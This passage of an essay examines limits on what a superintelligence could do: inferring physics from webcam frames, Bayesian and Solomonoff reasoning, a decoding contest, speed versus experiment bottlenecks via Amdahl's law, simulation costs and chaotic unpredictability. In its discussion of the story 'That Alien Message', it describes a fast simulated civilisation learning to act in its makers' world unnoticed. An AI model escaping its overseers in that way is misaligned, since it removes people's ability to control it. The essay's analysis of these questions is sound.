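and dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, with no other forces, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres. titotal's figure is about a tenth of an nanometre, because the essay uses the force as if it were the acceleration and forgets to divide by the mass. It also gives the apples five days to collide, when they would take about 30 hours. These slips make no difference to the argument. A pixel 1 millimetre wide is still about 750,000 times larger than the movement, and three frames last less than a tenth of a second, not ten seconds.

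Even a huge collection of videos might not be enough to detect the gravitational attraction between two apples. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is over seven billion times that attraction. If the breeze blew in random directions, its effects would gradually average out. But two apples close together change the flow of air around them, which may make them drift towards each other, so the average could contain a false attraction much larger than the real one.

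The webcam footage seems at first to count against Newton. Two apples fall side by side at the same rate, and neither approaches the other. To explain this by attraction between masses, the machine has to suppose there is an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away than the apples are from each other. titotal thinks several other theories are simpler: the ground exerts a constant force on everything, objects fall because of some unseen property like electric charge, or they naturally accelerate until something stops them. A commenter replied that planets are not such a strange idea for a mind that can imagine a universe larger than the frame. This seems right, but it shows only that a planet is possible and provides no evidence for one.

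Another of titotal's rival theories is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. This is an awkward choice, because one of Einstein's starting points for general relativity was that objects in a closed, accelerating laboratory appear to fall just as they do under gravity. A machine that noticed the same thing might well think of general relativity, though it still couldn't tell from the film whether the camera was on a spaceship or a planet.

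The machine also cannot tell how gravity depends on distance. Several commenters said an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, since anything that spreads out evenly from a point thins out with the square of the distance. titotal agreed the law would be worth considering, but asked what evidence the machine would have that the force changes with distance at all. Near the ground, the Earth's pull weakens by about three parts in ten million per metre of height, which over three frames would change the 1.1-centimetre effect by about 3 nanometres.

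titotal's more general point is that physicists discovered these laws by isolating one variable at a time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls with a delicate balance that he had to protect from draughts, and nobody makes such a measurement by accident. The blade of grass is worse than the apple in this respect. Its shape depends on its weight, its density and the stiffness of its cells, none of which the picture reveals. The best early evidence for general relativity came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 arcseconds (titotal gives 38), or about a hundredth of a degree. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers needed long records of Mercury's position to find the first effect, and photographs of a solar eclipse to confirm the second.

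titotal ends with a trick. The essay includes a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invites readers to think about how a machine could get from these to general relativity. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, and the programs that made them contain neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine has no way to be sure that its own pictures are different. If it lives in a simulation of an apple in a room, the programmer probably just told objects to accelerate downwards.

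### When two theories predict the same pixels

Most of the disagreement disappears once the question is about probabilities. Let R be general relativity, N Newton's theory, and D the film. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | D) / P(N | D) = [P(R) / P(N)] × [P(D | R) / P(D | N)]

The left-hand side is the odds after seeing the film, and the first term on the right is the odds before. The last term compares how well the two theories predict the film. If they predict the same pixels, it equals 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many frames the film has.

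The two theories do predict the same pixels. For an apple that falls one metre, the size of the relativistic effects relative to the Newtonian ones is about

g × h / c² = 9.8 × 1 / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

so they would shift the apple by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. A pixel is ten trillion times wider.

A perfect reasoner might extract even this effect from enough frames, but it would need about 4 × 10²⁸ of them to get 300 bits of evidence. This estimate supposes that each frame locates the apple to within about one pixel, with normally distributed errors. The expected evidence for the true theory from each frame is then half the square of the shift in pixels, or 5 × 10⁻²⁷ natural units (about 7 × 10⁻²⁷ bits). Recording enough frames at 30 per second would take over 10¹⁹ years. The calculation also assumes that nothing else, such as titotal's breeze, ever pushes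 the apple systematically in one direction.

So the odds between the two theories don't change. For a reasoner that weighs hypotheses by simplicity, as Solomonoff induction does, those odds depend on the length of the shortest program for each theory. If the program for general relativity is 300 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, its relative weight is 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. The 300 bits is only an illustration, and if the programs were the same length, the two weights would be equal.

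This is why both Yudkowsky and titotal can seem obviously right. General relativity is "under consideration" in the sense that it has a positive weight, but so does every other computable theory, and they all had one before the webcam was switched on. A machine might also have worked out the equations in detail, but it could have done that without seeing an apple. The frames rule out worlds in which nothing accelerates, which raises the probability of Einstein's theory and Newton's by the same factor, so they give the machine no reason to prefer Einstein's. titotal's conclusion therefore holds, although it refutes a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made.

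### Is general relativity the simpler theory?

One commenter accepted that the film can't separate the two theories, but asked why titotal treated Newton's as the default. In suitable units, Einstein's field equations are just

G = 8πT

where G describes the curvature of space and time, and T the matter and energy in them. A superintelligence that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find this as natural as people find flat space. The commenter suspected titotal of charging Einstein for the cost of defining curved space while letting Newton have flat space for free.

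titotal answered that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, that Einstein's equations get ugly when someone writes them out in full, and that a programmer who wanted to simulate a falling apple would use neither. The commenter thought the last point confused two kinds of simplicity. A programmer has to round off positions to a limited number of digits, but doesn't conclude that real positions are rounded off. Similarly, a law can be short to state and expensive to calculate. Solomonoff induction counts only the length of the program.

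In the end, titotal conceded that general relativity may have been the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew. But Einstein already had James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and good evidence that the speed of light is the same for every observer, while the machine with three frames has neither. The commenter wasn't defending the claim about three frames and thought it might be an overstatement.

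The dispute has no neutral answer, because a different universal machine could easily add or remove 300 bits. One with curved geometry built in would allow a short description of Einstein's theory. But this hardly strengthens the case for general relativity as an explanation of the apple, because in any ordinary language, a rule that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate is shorter than both theories and predicts the same pixels.

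### Clues other than the fall

The more promising replies to titotal are based on everything in the picture except the apple's movement. Some commenters suggested starting with light. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, so the coloured fringes in a photograph might show that the three colour channels measure the same kind of thing at different frequencies. The machine could then try to work out the spectrum of sunlight, the laws of electromagnetism, and finally relativity. titotal replied that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, through filters whose frequencies the machine doesn't know, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three points. At least one commenter agreed that the task would be much easier with a spectrograph.

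Another reply starts from the existence of the apple. A world with only Newtonian mechanics wouldn't have apples, because atoms would not be stable and there would be no chemistry. Very few possible laws of physics would produce people who build cameras and show pictures to machines. A reasoner that could work out what every set of laws leads to would therefore learn something about physics just from seeing an apple. This resembles Yudkowsky's own description of the theoretical limit, in which someone with infinite computing power simulates every simple universe and looks for those that contain an Earth where the stars flicker in the right order.

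The existence of apples makes the last factor in the Bayes' rule calculation above differ from 1. It most directly supports quantum mechanics, since chemistry hardly depends on the fine details of gravity. However, another commenter noted that a theory combining quantum mechanics with special relativity leaves few options for gravity. If a particle carries the force, its effects must look like general relativity when gravity is weak. A reasoner could conceivably get from apples to chemistry, then to quantum theory, and then to general relativity.

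This is probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's claim, but it requires the machine to calculate which laws of physics lead to apples. A machine with unlimited computing power could do this, but it may be impossible for a physical one, so the argument doesn't establish a minimum for what a real superintelligence could do. One commenter asked titotal which kind of reasoner the essay was about, and the strength of this argument depends heavily on the answer.

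titotal's rendered apple is a problem for this reply too, since computer graphics need no chemistry. Defenders responded that somebody made the graphics, and that the machine could ask what kind of universe contains people who draw apples. The chain of inference gets longer with each step, and the machine also has to consider universes whose inhabitants draw things that could never exist there.

The complete hypothesis may also be too long. The laws of physics don't predict any pixels until the machine adds a description of where the camera is, what it is pointing at and how it turns light into numbers. Commenters called these additions bridge rules, and one suggested that they might take up a megabyte, or about 8 million bits. If the three frames compress to 2 million bits, a program that stores the compressed film is 6 million bits shorter than one that describes the world. A reasoner that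 prefers short programs would choose the stored film. More data would solve this problem, because the description of the world stays roughly the same length while the stored film keeps getting longer. A year of varied video could justify a detailed model of the Earth, though a year of falling apples would still not distinguish Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's.

### A contest in decoding

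In 2008, a reader asked Yudkowsky for a proof of concept, such as a finite version of AIXI that would look at three frames of a ball and report its hypotheses. Yudkowsky answered that by the time anyone could run this test on an AI, they would either have worked out how to make it friendly or be as good as dead.

In June 2022, members of LessWrong argued about the more modest question of whether a clever reader could make sense of an unfamiliar file at all. One side thought that inferring physics from a single frame was barely beyond human ability. A mathematically minded programmer could notice that the data nearly repeat every few bytes, guess that they form a grid, and try out simple three-dimensional scenes until one fitted. The other side thought this programmer would be using unacknowledged knowledge of cameras and physics. One critic gave the example of a megabyte of readings from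 a machine's sensors. Anyone could compress the file and discover, say, that certain groups of four bytes change slowly. But the four bytes might be a whole number, a fraction in binary notation or two separate readings, and even a correct guess would not turn a thermometer's raw output into a temperature without its calibration table.

Later that month another member turned the argument into a contest. In its fictional premise, a friend at NASA sends a cryptanalyst a 16,760-byte file that may come from aliens. Participants could work together and had about two weeks to describe exactly how the file had been generated, preferably with a short program, but they finished in two days.

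The participants first noticed patterns that recurred every eight bytes, the standard size for storing decimal numbers on a computer. Reading the file this way, they found 2,095 numbers between about −4 and 4.2, starting with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Some numbers were exactly half of an earlier one, and many came in pairs that differed only in their sign. One participant used these clues to find the rule.

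The program starts with the first three numbers and works through the list, appending new numbers to the end. At each step it reads the next two numbers, x and y. If either is above 2 or below −2, it appends x/2 and moves forward one place. Otherwise it appends xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves forward two places. For example, 1.3 and 2.1 produce 0.65, because 2.1 is above 2. The next pair, 2.1 and −0.5, produces 1.05. Then −0.5 and 0.65 produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The participant's program reproduced the file exactly.

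The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but also said the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard human number format, which real aliens would not use, although several participants resisted it because the cover story was about aliens. The file also recorded every step of the process, whereas a webcam records a small part of a much larger system.

The contest is good evidence that people can find an unfamiliar rule quickly when the data determine it. A program of a few hundred characters generated all 16,760 bytes, so no other explanation was nearly as good. The contest provides little evidence about the apple, because several theories fit the three frames equally well. The critic with the sensor readings had also asked for an explanation of what the numbers meant, which the participants never had to give.

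A follow-up on the same forum, *Challenge*, made the search harder. The program that generated its file was about as short and simple as the first one and used only basic operations on whole numbers, but it took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Testing a million guesses by running programs that slow, one after another on a similar machine, would take 19 years.

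## How much could it achieve by thinking faster?

The frames in *That Alien Message* keep arriving long after the physicists have worked out the laws behind them. After thousands of years, the watchers realise that the frames show creatures moving objects with tentacles and making signs, apparently to teach them the word "rock". The watchers conclude that their universe is a simulation and that its makers are powerful but not very bright. The makers take another million years to explain how to send a signal back.

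For the makers, all this happens quickly. Three of their days are half a billion years for the civilisation, so the people inside live faster by a factor of

(5 × 10⁸ × 365) / 3 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰

One second for the makers is nearly 2,000 years for the civilisation. The ten years between frames last about 5 milliseconds for the makers, who are sending video at roughly 190 frames per second, and the million-year wait lasts less than nine minutes. By the end of the three days, the civilisation can act in the makers' world without the makers having noticed anything.

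This is a floor argument in which humans stand in for a superintelligence, and their main advantage is time. If they could achieve so much, so could a machine that thinks at least as well and as fast. A *speed superintelligence* is a mind that thinks as people do, only much faster. Speed multiplies the abilities a mind already has, so it would do little for Kennaway's desk calculator but a lot for the people in the story, who are already capable.

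### How fast could a machine think?

Yudkowsky and Soares give a rough estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second, so transistors are at least 10⁷ times faster. If a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that took well over a thousand steps in series. They present the figure as what existing hardware permits and don't predict that anyone will build such a machine.

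At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would do 27 years of human thinking in a day and 82 years in three days. It would need 50,000 years to do the half a billion years of thinking in the story. Physics may allow much higher speeds, but on this estimate the story exaggerates the advantage of a machine built from today's transistors by a factor of about six million.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined less speed and more copies. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of copies of one system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Extra copies can't fully replace speed. A million copies can read a million papers in the time one takes to read a single paper, but they can't start the second step of an argument until the first is finished.

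The story is at the other extreme. For most of it, nearly everyone is in cryonic suspension, and a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth. A crew of nine working for half a billion years adds up to 4.5 billion person-years, which today's world population lives through in about seven months. So the total amount of thinking is not extraordinary. The civilisation's advantage is that each thought can build on a very long series of earlier ones.

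### What else does the civilisation have?

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the civilisation cooperates over ages, has access to its makers' experiments and deals with a physics that it can simulate. A machine might lack any of these advantages.

The nine members of the crew are clones known to work well together, supervised by computer safeguards. About a hundred million people serve in turn, for 45 years each, so their plans survive some 11 million complete changes of crew over about 500 million years. No human institution has lasted even a thousandth of that time. The story assumes that the crews keep cooperating. Copies of a single program might cooperate better than people do, or small changes in their goals might build up until they no longer agreed.

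The civilisation also reads a handful of the makers' physics papers and learns more from the experiments than the makers did. But somebody in the makers' world had to carry out those experiments, at the makers' speed. Real machines can similarly learn from the scientific literature. titotal, who criticised the claim about the falling apple, accepts that a machine with internet access could look up every law of physics that matters in everyday life. The literature is less help with questions that nobody has tested.

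Finally, the people do their engineering in simulation. They spend about a century on one hard problem, while a twentieth of a second passes for the makers. Their direct dealings with the makers take a little over half an hour on the makers' clock. Even in Yudkowsky's own story, then, the people must spend nearly all of the remaining 71 hours waiting for things to happen in the makers' world at its ordinary speed.

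### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought that scenarios of this kind confuse intelligence with work. He called this mistake "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium. He argued that no amount of thought will reveal how a cell ages, because scientists don't yet have the data, and the experiments that would provide them take days, months or years. A computer can simulate a cell faster than a real cell lives, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells.

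Kelly's essay makes one point about information and another about time. On information, he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Amodei agrees that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them. titotal gives an everyday example, in which a machine tries to guess a user's password from a week of conversation. The password is the name of the user's first cat, which a stranger named before the family adopted it. The conversation has practically no correlation with the name, so another million years of thinking would not help.

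A biologist studying cell growth, for example, can get data from a dish of cells but has to wait for the cells to grow. Faster thinking can speed up such a project, and we can calculate by how much.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, of which a fraction *f* is thinking and the rest is waiting for the world. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, so its speed increases by a factor of

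1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program when they can share only part of the work. However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − *f*).

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also part of their supplement. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. The table shows the same calculation for other projects.

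| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time at human speed, going from 100 times human speed to 10,000 times makes the project only 9% faster. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human can finish a project 1,000 times faster only if thinking makes up about 99.91% of the original time. A ten-year project could then include little more than three days of anything other than thinking.

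Kelly suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science, but he hopes that a superintelligent AI will accelerate discovery significantly. By the same formula, if thinking were 20% of the work, infinitely fast thought would make science at most 1.25 times as fast. The AI would need to improve the experiments too to produce the significant acceleration he hopes for.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours might not develop technology a thousand times faster. They disagree with Kelly about whether the amount of waiting is fixed.

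### Choosing better experiments

People already test less when each test takes more time or money. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers try things and fix whatever breaks, because each attempt takes little of either. Engineers who build space probes think for much longer before each launch and fit as many instruments as they can. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a one-day experiment would feel like a 27-year space mission, so it would have a strong reason to plan as the probe engineers do.

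Suppose a technician has 1,000 samples, exactly one of which is contaminated, and a reliable test that takes a day. Testing the samples one after another would take about 500 days on average. A better plan is to mix drops from half the samples, test the mixture to find out which half contains the contaminated sample, and repeat the process on that half until one sample is left, which takes ten days.

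An even better plan takes one day. The technician numbers the samples from 0 to 999 and writes each number with ten binary digits. She then makes ten mixtures, one for each digit, putting a sample into a mixture if its number has a 1 in that place. She tests all ten mixtures at the same time, and the results give the binary digits of the contaminated sample's number.

Even a cleverer plan would need at least ten tests to guarantee an answer, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases. Any plan that uses this test would also take at least a day. But the wait has fallen by a factor of about 500 without any change to the equipment.

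If better planning divides the waiting by *k*, the formula becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*)/*k* + *f*/*s*)

With *f* at 90% and *s* at 10,000, the project is about 10 times faster when *k* is 1, 99 times when *k* is 10, and 917 times when *k* is 100. So a superintelligence that chose its experiments well could gain much more than one that only thought quickly. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, raises the possibility that a higher intelligence would need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. If the experiments ran one after another, *k* would be 100. However, the samples in the example are unusually convenient because they can be mixed together, which a biologist can't do with patients.

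Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways to reduce waiting. A good reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can also run many unreliable tests at once and combine the results, or build a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true. As an example of the last method, they cite GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time both with and without Einstein's corrections. This works well for one uncertainty, but a design that depends on ten independent yes-or-no questions has to allow for 1,024 combinations.

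### How often was thinking the bottleneck?

History offers some evidence that people can have the materials or knowledge for a discovery long before they think of it. *Think Twice* points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, long before anyone built a microscope. Amodei gives the modern example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He adds that a small number of researchers, often the same people, make a large share of the major discoveries in biology, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments.

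These examples show that people sometimes overlook evidence they already have. They don't show how often this happens, because they were chosen with hindsight. One could just as easily list discoveries that came soon after a new instrument, and Amodei himself says that many of biology's great advances were new tools for measurement.

*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years. The essay estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war. That estimate is subjective, and several of the inventions, including radar and the jet engine, were well into development before 1939. The acceleration also came largely from more money and more researchers.

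The Human Genome Project provides better numbers. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its planners expected it to take 15 years, and it finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods. That made it only 1.15 times as fast as planned overall. But most of the mapping happened in the last two years, so the rate in those years was at least 5.5 times the average rate in the previous eleven. Researchers worked much faster once they had better equipment, but getting it took most of the project.

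Yudkowsky and Soares's most interesting case is general relativity. They say that eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data, by photographing the eclipse of 1919, and that the delay held up no real progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. Eight years is right only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, rather than in 1915, when he completed the theory. His 1911 figure was about half the correct one, and he fixed it by finishing the theory, without any new photographs. This helps Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since it shows a physicist correcting a prediction by thought alone. But a civilisation confident enough to skip the test in 1911 would have accepted the wrong figure.

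A recent discovery combined a fast search by AI with slow testing by humans. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery, which came from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 agents running on its model Claude searched DNA data for 21 hours, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Human scientists did all the experiments, and the system's function is still unknown. It is also unclear how much the search contributed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his group had studied the enzymes for four years and shared key findings with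 Claude while using it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' transcripts.

### Delays that remain

Amodei takes a position between Kelly and the people Kelly criticised. He argues that researchers should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", just as an economist might ask how much more pilots would help an air force that had run out of planes. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and customs, and the laws of physics. Some of these weaken with time. For example, a clever enough biologist might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

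He guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times the normal rate. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but "very skeptical" about 100 years of progress in one year. Although both would be about 100 times the normal rate or more, he expects a delay that stays the same however many projects are running, because researchers have to repeat some experiments a certain number of times, each time learning from the last.

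Suppose the longest such chain takes four years, and that everything else proceeds in parallel at 500 years of ordinary progress per year. A century of progress then takes 4.2 years, and a thousand years of progress takes only 6. These numbers are invented, but they show that a limit on how soon the first results arrive need not limit how many eventually do. The weak point is the assumption that the chain stays the same length, since a thousand years of progress might well include longer chains than a century does. However, Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other.

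Medical trials contain both kinds of delay. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because small effects are hard to detect. The number of patients a trial needs is generally inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs one twenty-fifth as many patients. A superintelligence that designed better drugs would therefore have less testing to do. But proving that a drug doubles the human lifespan would take decades, however well the drug worked. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would give an answer sooner. Kelly could fairly reply that researchers would have to check the markers against real lifespans, which would also take decades.

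### When the thinking is also slow

If experiments take too long, a fast thinker can try to simulate them, as the civilisation in the story does. titotal, who works on such simulations, argues that this only moves the difficulty from experiment to computation. One of the simplest properties of a semiconductor is its *band gap*, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which determines the colour of an LED. Physicists know the equation that governs it, but describing *N* electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction takes about 10^(3*N*) numbers. For the 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

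Each extra electron multiplies the work by at least 1,000. A computer 10,000 times faster can therefore handle one more electron in the same time, and even the 60-billion-fold speed advantage in the story allows only three more.

In practice, physicists use approximations. A quick one often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two, while one of the most accurate is still off by 8% for diamond. In titotal's example, the accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. A machine 10,000 times faster could do the 10,000-electron calculation in about two years, but a laboratory could probably make the material and measure it sooner.

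Some readers replied that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had far outperformed earlier approximations without solving the underlying equations. titotal answered that its accuracy was closer to 90% than 99.9%, and that success with one problem doesn't show that another is equally easy. Nobody knows how good the approximations can get. titotal's figures are strong evidence that speed alone would not be enough, but they are of little use for judging a machine that could invent better methods.

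Another reader objected that proving a task impossible under certain restrictions only means that the machine has to find a way round them. titotal replied that people could defend any plan, however absurd, by saying that the machine would think of something else. titotal has the stronger argument when the question is the least a superintelligence could do. Someone who claims that it could do at least a certain thing has to show that some method would work, and the critic doesn't have to rule out every alternative. The reader would be right if titotal were claiming an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

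The same dispute arises in AI research, where the experiments are computations. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI systems that improve AI software would soon run short of computing power. A sceptic would say that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, so beyond a certain point having more AI systems to write the code makes no difference. The note argues that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. It concludes that there is a good chance of avoiding the bottleneck until late in the process, though Forethought calls this rough research and is less confident in it than usual. The AI systems would also need computing power to think, so a company that made them faster might have less left for experiments.

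## How far ahead could it predict?

A machine that could predict the result of an experiment wouldn't have to wait for it. Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict everything because it knew every force and the position of every object, though it would also need to know their velocities. It could describe the largest bodies and the lightest atom with a single formula, and "nothing would be uncertain" to it. Laplace thought astronomy gave people a feeble idea of such a mind, but that they would always remain infinitely far from it.

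Heninger and Johnson quote this passage because it supports a common assumption about superintelligence. If the world is as predictable as Laplace believed, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to excel at almost anything. But Laplace's imagined intelligence has perfect data as well as unlimited power to calculate. A superintelligence would calculate far better than people, but it would still have to measure the world with instruments.

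### Why an approximate present is not enough

Approximate data are often good enough. If we measure a train's speed as 100 kilometres per hour and are wrong by 1%, our prediction of its position will be off by 1 kilometre after an hour and 2 kilometres after two. In a *chaotic system*, small uncertainties instead grow exponentially with time.

Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, gives the example of a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, then drops the 1 in front of the point if there is one. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first, so 0.1011001 becomes 0.011001. Although the rule is simple and exact, an observer loses one known digit at each step, so someone who knows only the first 20 digits of the starting number knows 19 digits of the next one and none after 20 steps.

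If a chaotic system doubles the uncertainty in a time T, an initial uncertainty δ grows to

δ × 2^(t/T)

after a time t. A forecast that can tolerate an error of Δ therefore lasts for

t = T × log₂(Δ/δ)

If T, the time an error takes to double, is one day, a ten-day forecast needs measurements a thousand times finer than the tolerable error, and a twenty-day forecast needs them a million times finer.

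Heninger and Johnson answer Laplace by arguing that even if exact knowledge of the present determines the exact future, approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future only for a short time. They give the weather as the classic example. After about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. Short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate, which Heninger and Johnson suspect is the combined effect of exponentially more computing power and an exponentially harder problem.

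### Twelve bounces

Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through an example in which the exact number is easy to calculate. He simplifies the game to three disks at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. The ball keeps a constant speed, even when it bounces, and the player wants to keep it among the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has radius R, and the shortest distance between two disks is L.

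1. Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly off the centre of a disk. If its path misses the centre by a distance b, it strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.
2. Now imagine a second path, parallel to the first and a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes the disk at an angle that differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
3. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the difference doubles, and the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other.
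4. The next disk is at least L away. By the time the ball gets there, the paths are at least 2L × dθ apart, which is 2L × db / (R cos θ).
5. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new uncertainty is at least 2L/R times the old one.

Heninger takes R as 2 centimetres and L as 5 centimetres, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. If the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is at least 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the next disk in the centre while another misses it.

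Heninger concludes that nobody can predict more than 12 bounces, however intelligent they are. A superintelligence with better cameras or a more precisely built table might do better than people after eight bounces, but would soon reach the same limit.

To follow a pinball through 1,000 bounces, a computer would need the ball's starting position to about 700 decimal places. A laptop could easily handle numbers of that length, but no one can supply the position that precisely, so a superintelligence would gain almost nothing from its greater power of thought. The chemistry simulations that titotal described are different because the calculation itself becomes impossibly long.

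### Is 12 a limit of principle?

Heninger says that even in principle, the ball's position can't be set more precisely than the width of an atom, and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Under this principle, the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum can't be less than ħ/2, where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass times velocity, so the principle restricts a heavy ball's position and velocity much less than an electron's.

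Heninger doesn't calculate what the principle allows for a pinball, but the calculation is short. A pinball weighs about 80 grams. If its position is uncertain by δx, its velocity must be uncertain by at least

ħ / (2m × δx) = 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ / δx

If δx is one atom's width, the velocity uncertainty is 6.6 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the ball takes a twentieth of a second to reach a disk 5 centimetres away, so the uncertain velocity shifts it by about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, which is negligible. The player could therefore prepare the position much more precisely before the velocity uncertainty mattered. The total uncertainty at the disk is smallest, at about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, when the initial position and the velocity each contribute about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres.

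That is nearly nine million times smaller than an atom, and if it grows fivefold with each bounce, it reaches the radius of a disk after 22 bounces. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) uses a slightly higher growth rate for colliding balls, 1 + 2L/R, because two paths are already some distance apart when they leave the collision. This makes the growth sixfold and lowers the limit to 20 bounces. The uncertainty principle therefore limits prediction to roughly 20 bounces on Heninger's idealised table, and his figure of 12 applies only to a player with atomic precision.

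The more important part of Heninger's argument still holds, because nearly nine million times more precision extends the prediction by only ten bounces. The table applies his fivefold growth to other starting points.

| Uncertainty at the start | Comparable to | Bounces until it reaches the radius of a disk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | A coarse grain of sand | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | A bacterium | 6 |
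| 10⁻¹⁰ metres | An atom | 12 |
| 10⁻¹³ metres | A thousandth of an atom | 16 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres | Less than a hundredth of a proton | 22 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | The Planck length | 47 |

Each thousandfold gain in precision adds about four bounces. The last row assumes more precision than the uncertainty principle allows, and many physicists doubt that distances shorter than the Planck length mean anything.

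These numbers are for a ball the size of a point. A real pinball is about 2.7 centimetres across, which leaves it less room between the disks, so its uncertainty would grow closer to threefold per bounce and the forecasts would last almost 50% longer. Other games have very different limits. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that quantum uncertainty dominates after 8 collisions in billiards, where a ball may roll a metre between collisions, and after 25 in bumper cars.

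A real table would become unpredictable sooner, because heat makes its atoms vibrate and air pushes on the ball. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) describes the physicist Michael Berry's estimate that even the gravitational pull of people standing near a billiard table makes ideal balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions. Berry also calculated that the pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a box of gas unpredictable after about 50 collisions between molecules. To predict the gas for longer than that, Laplace's intelligence would need to know where everything in the universe is.

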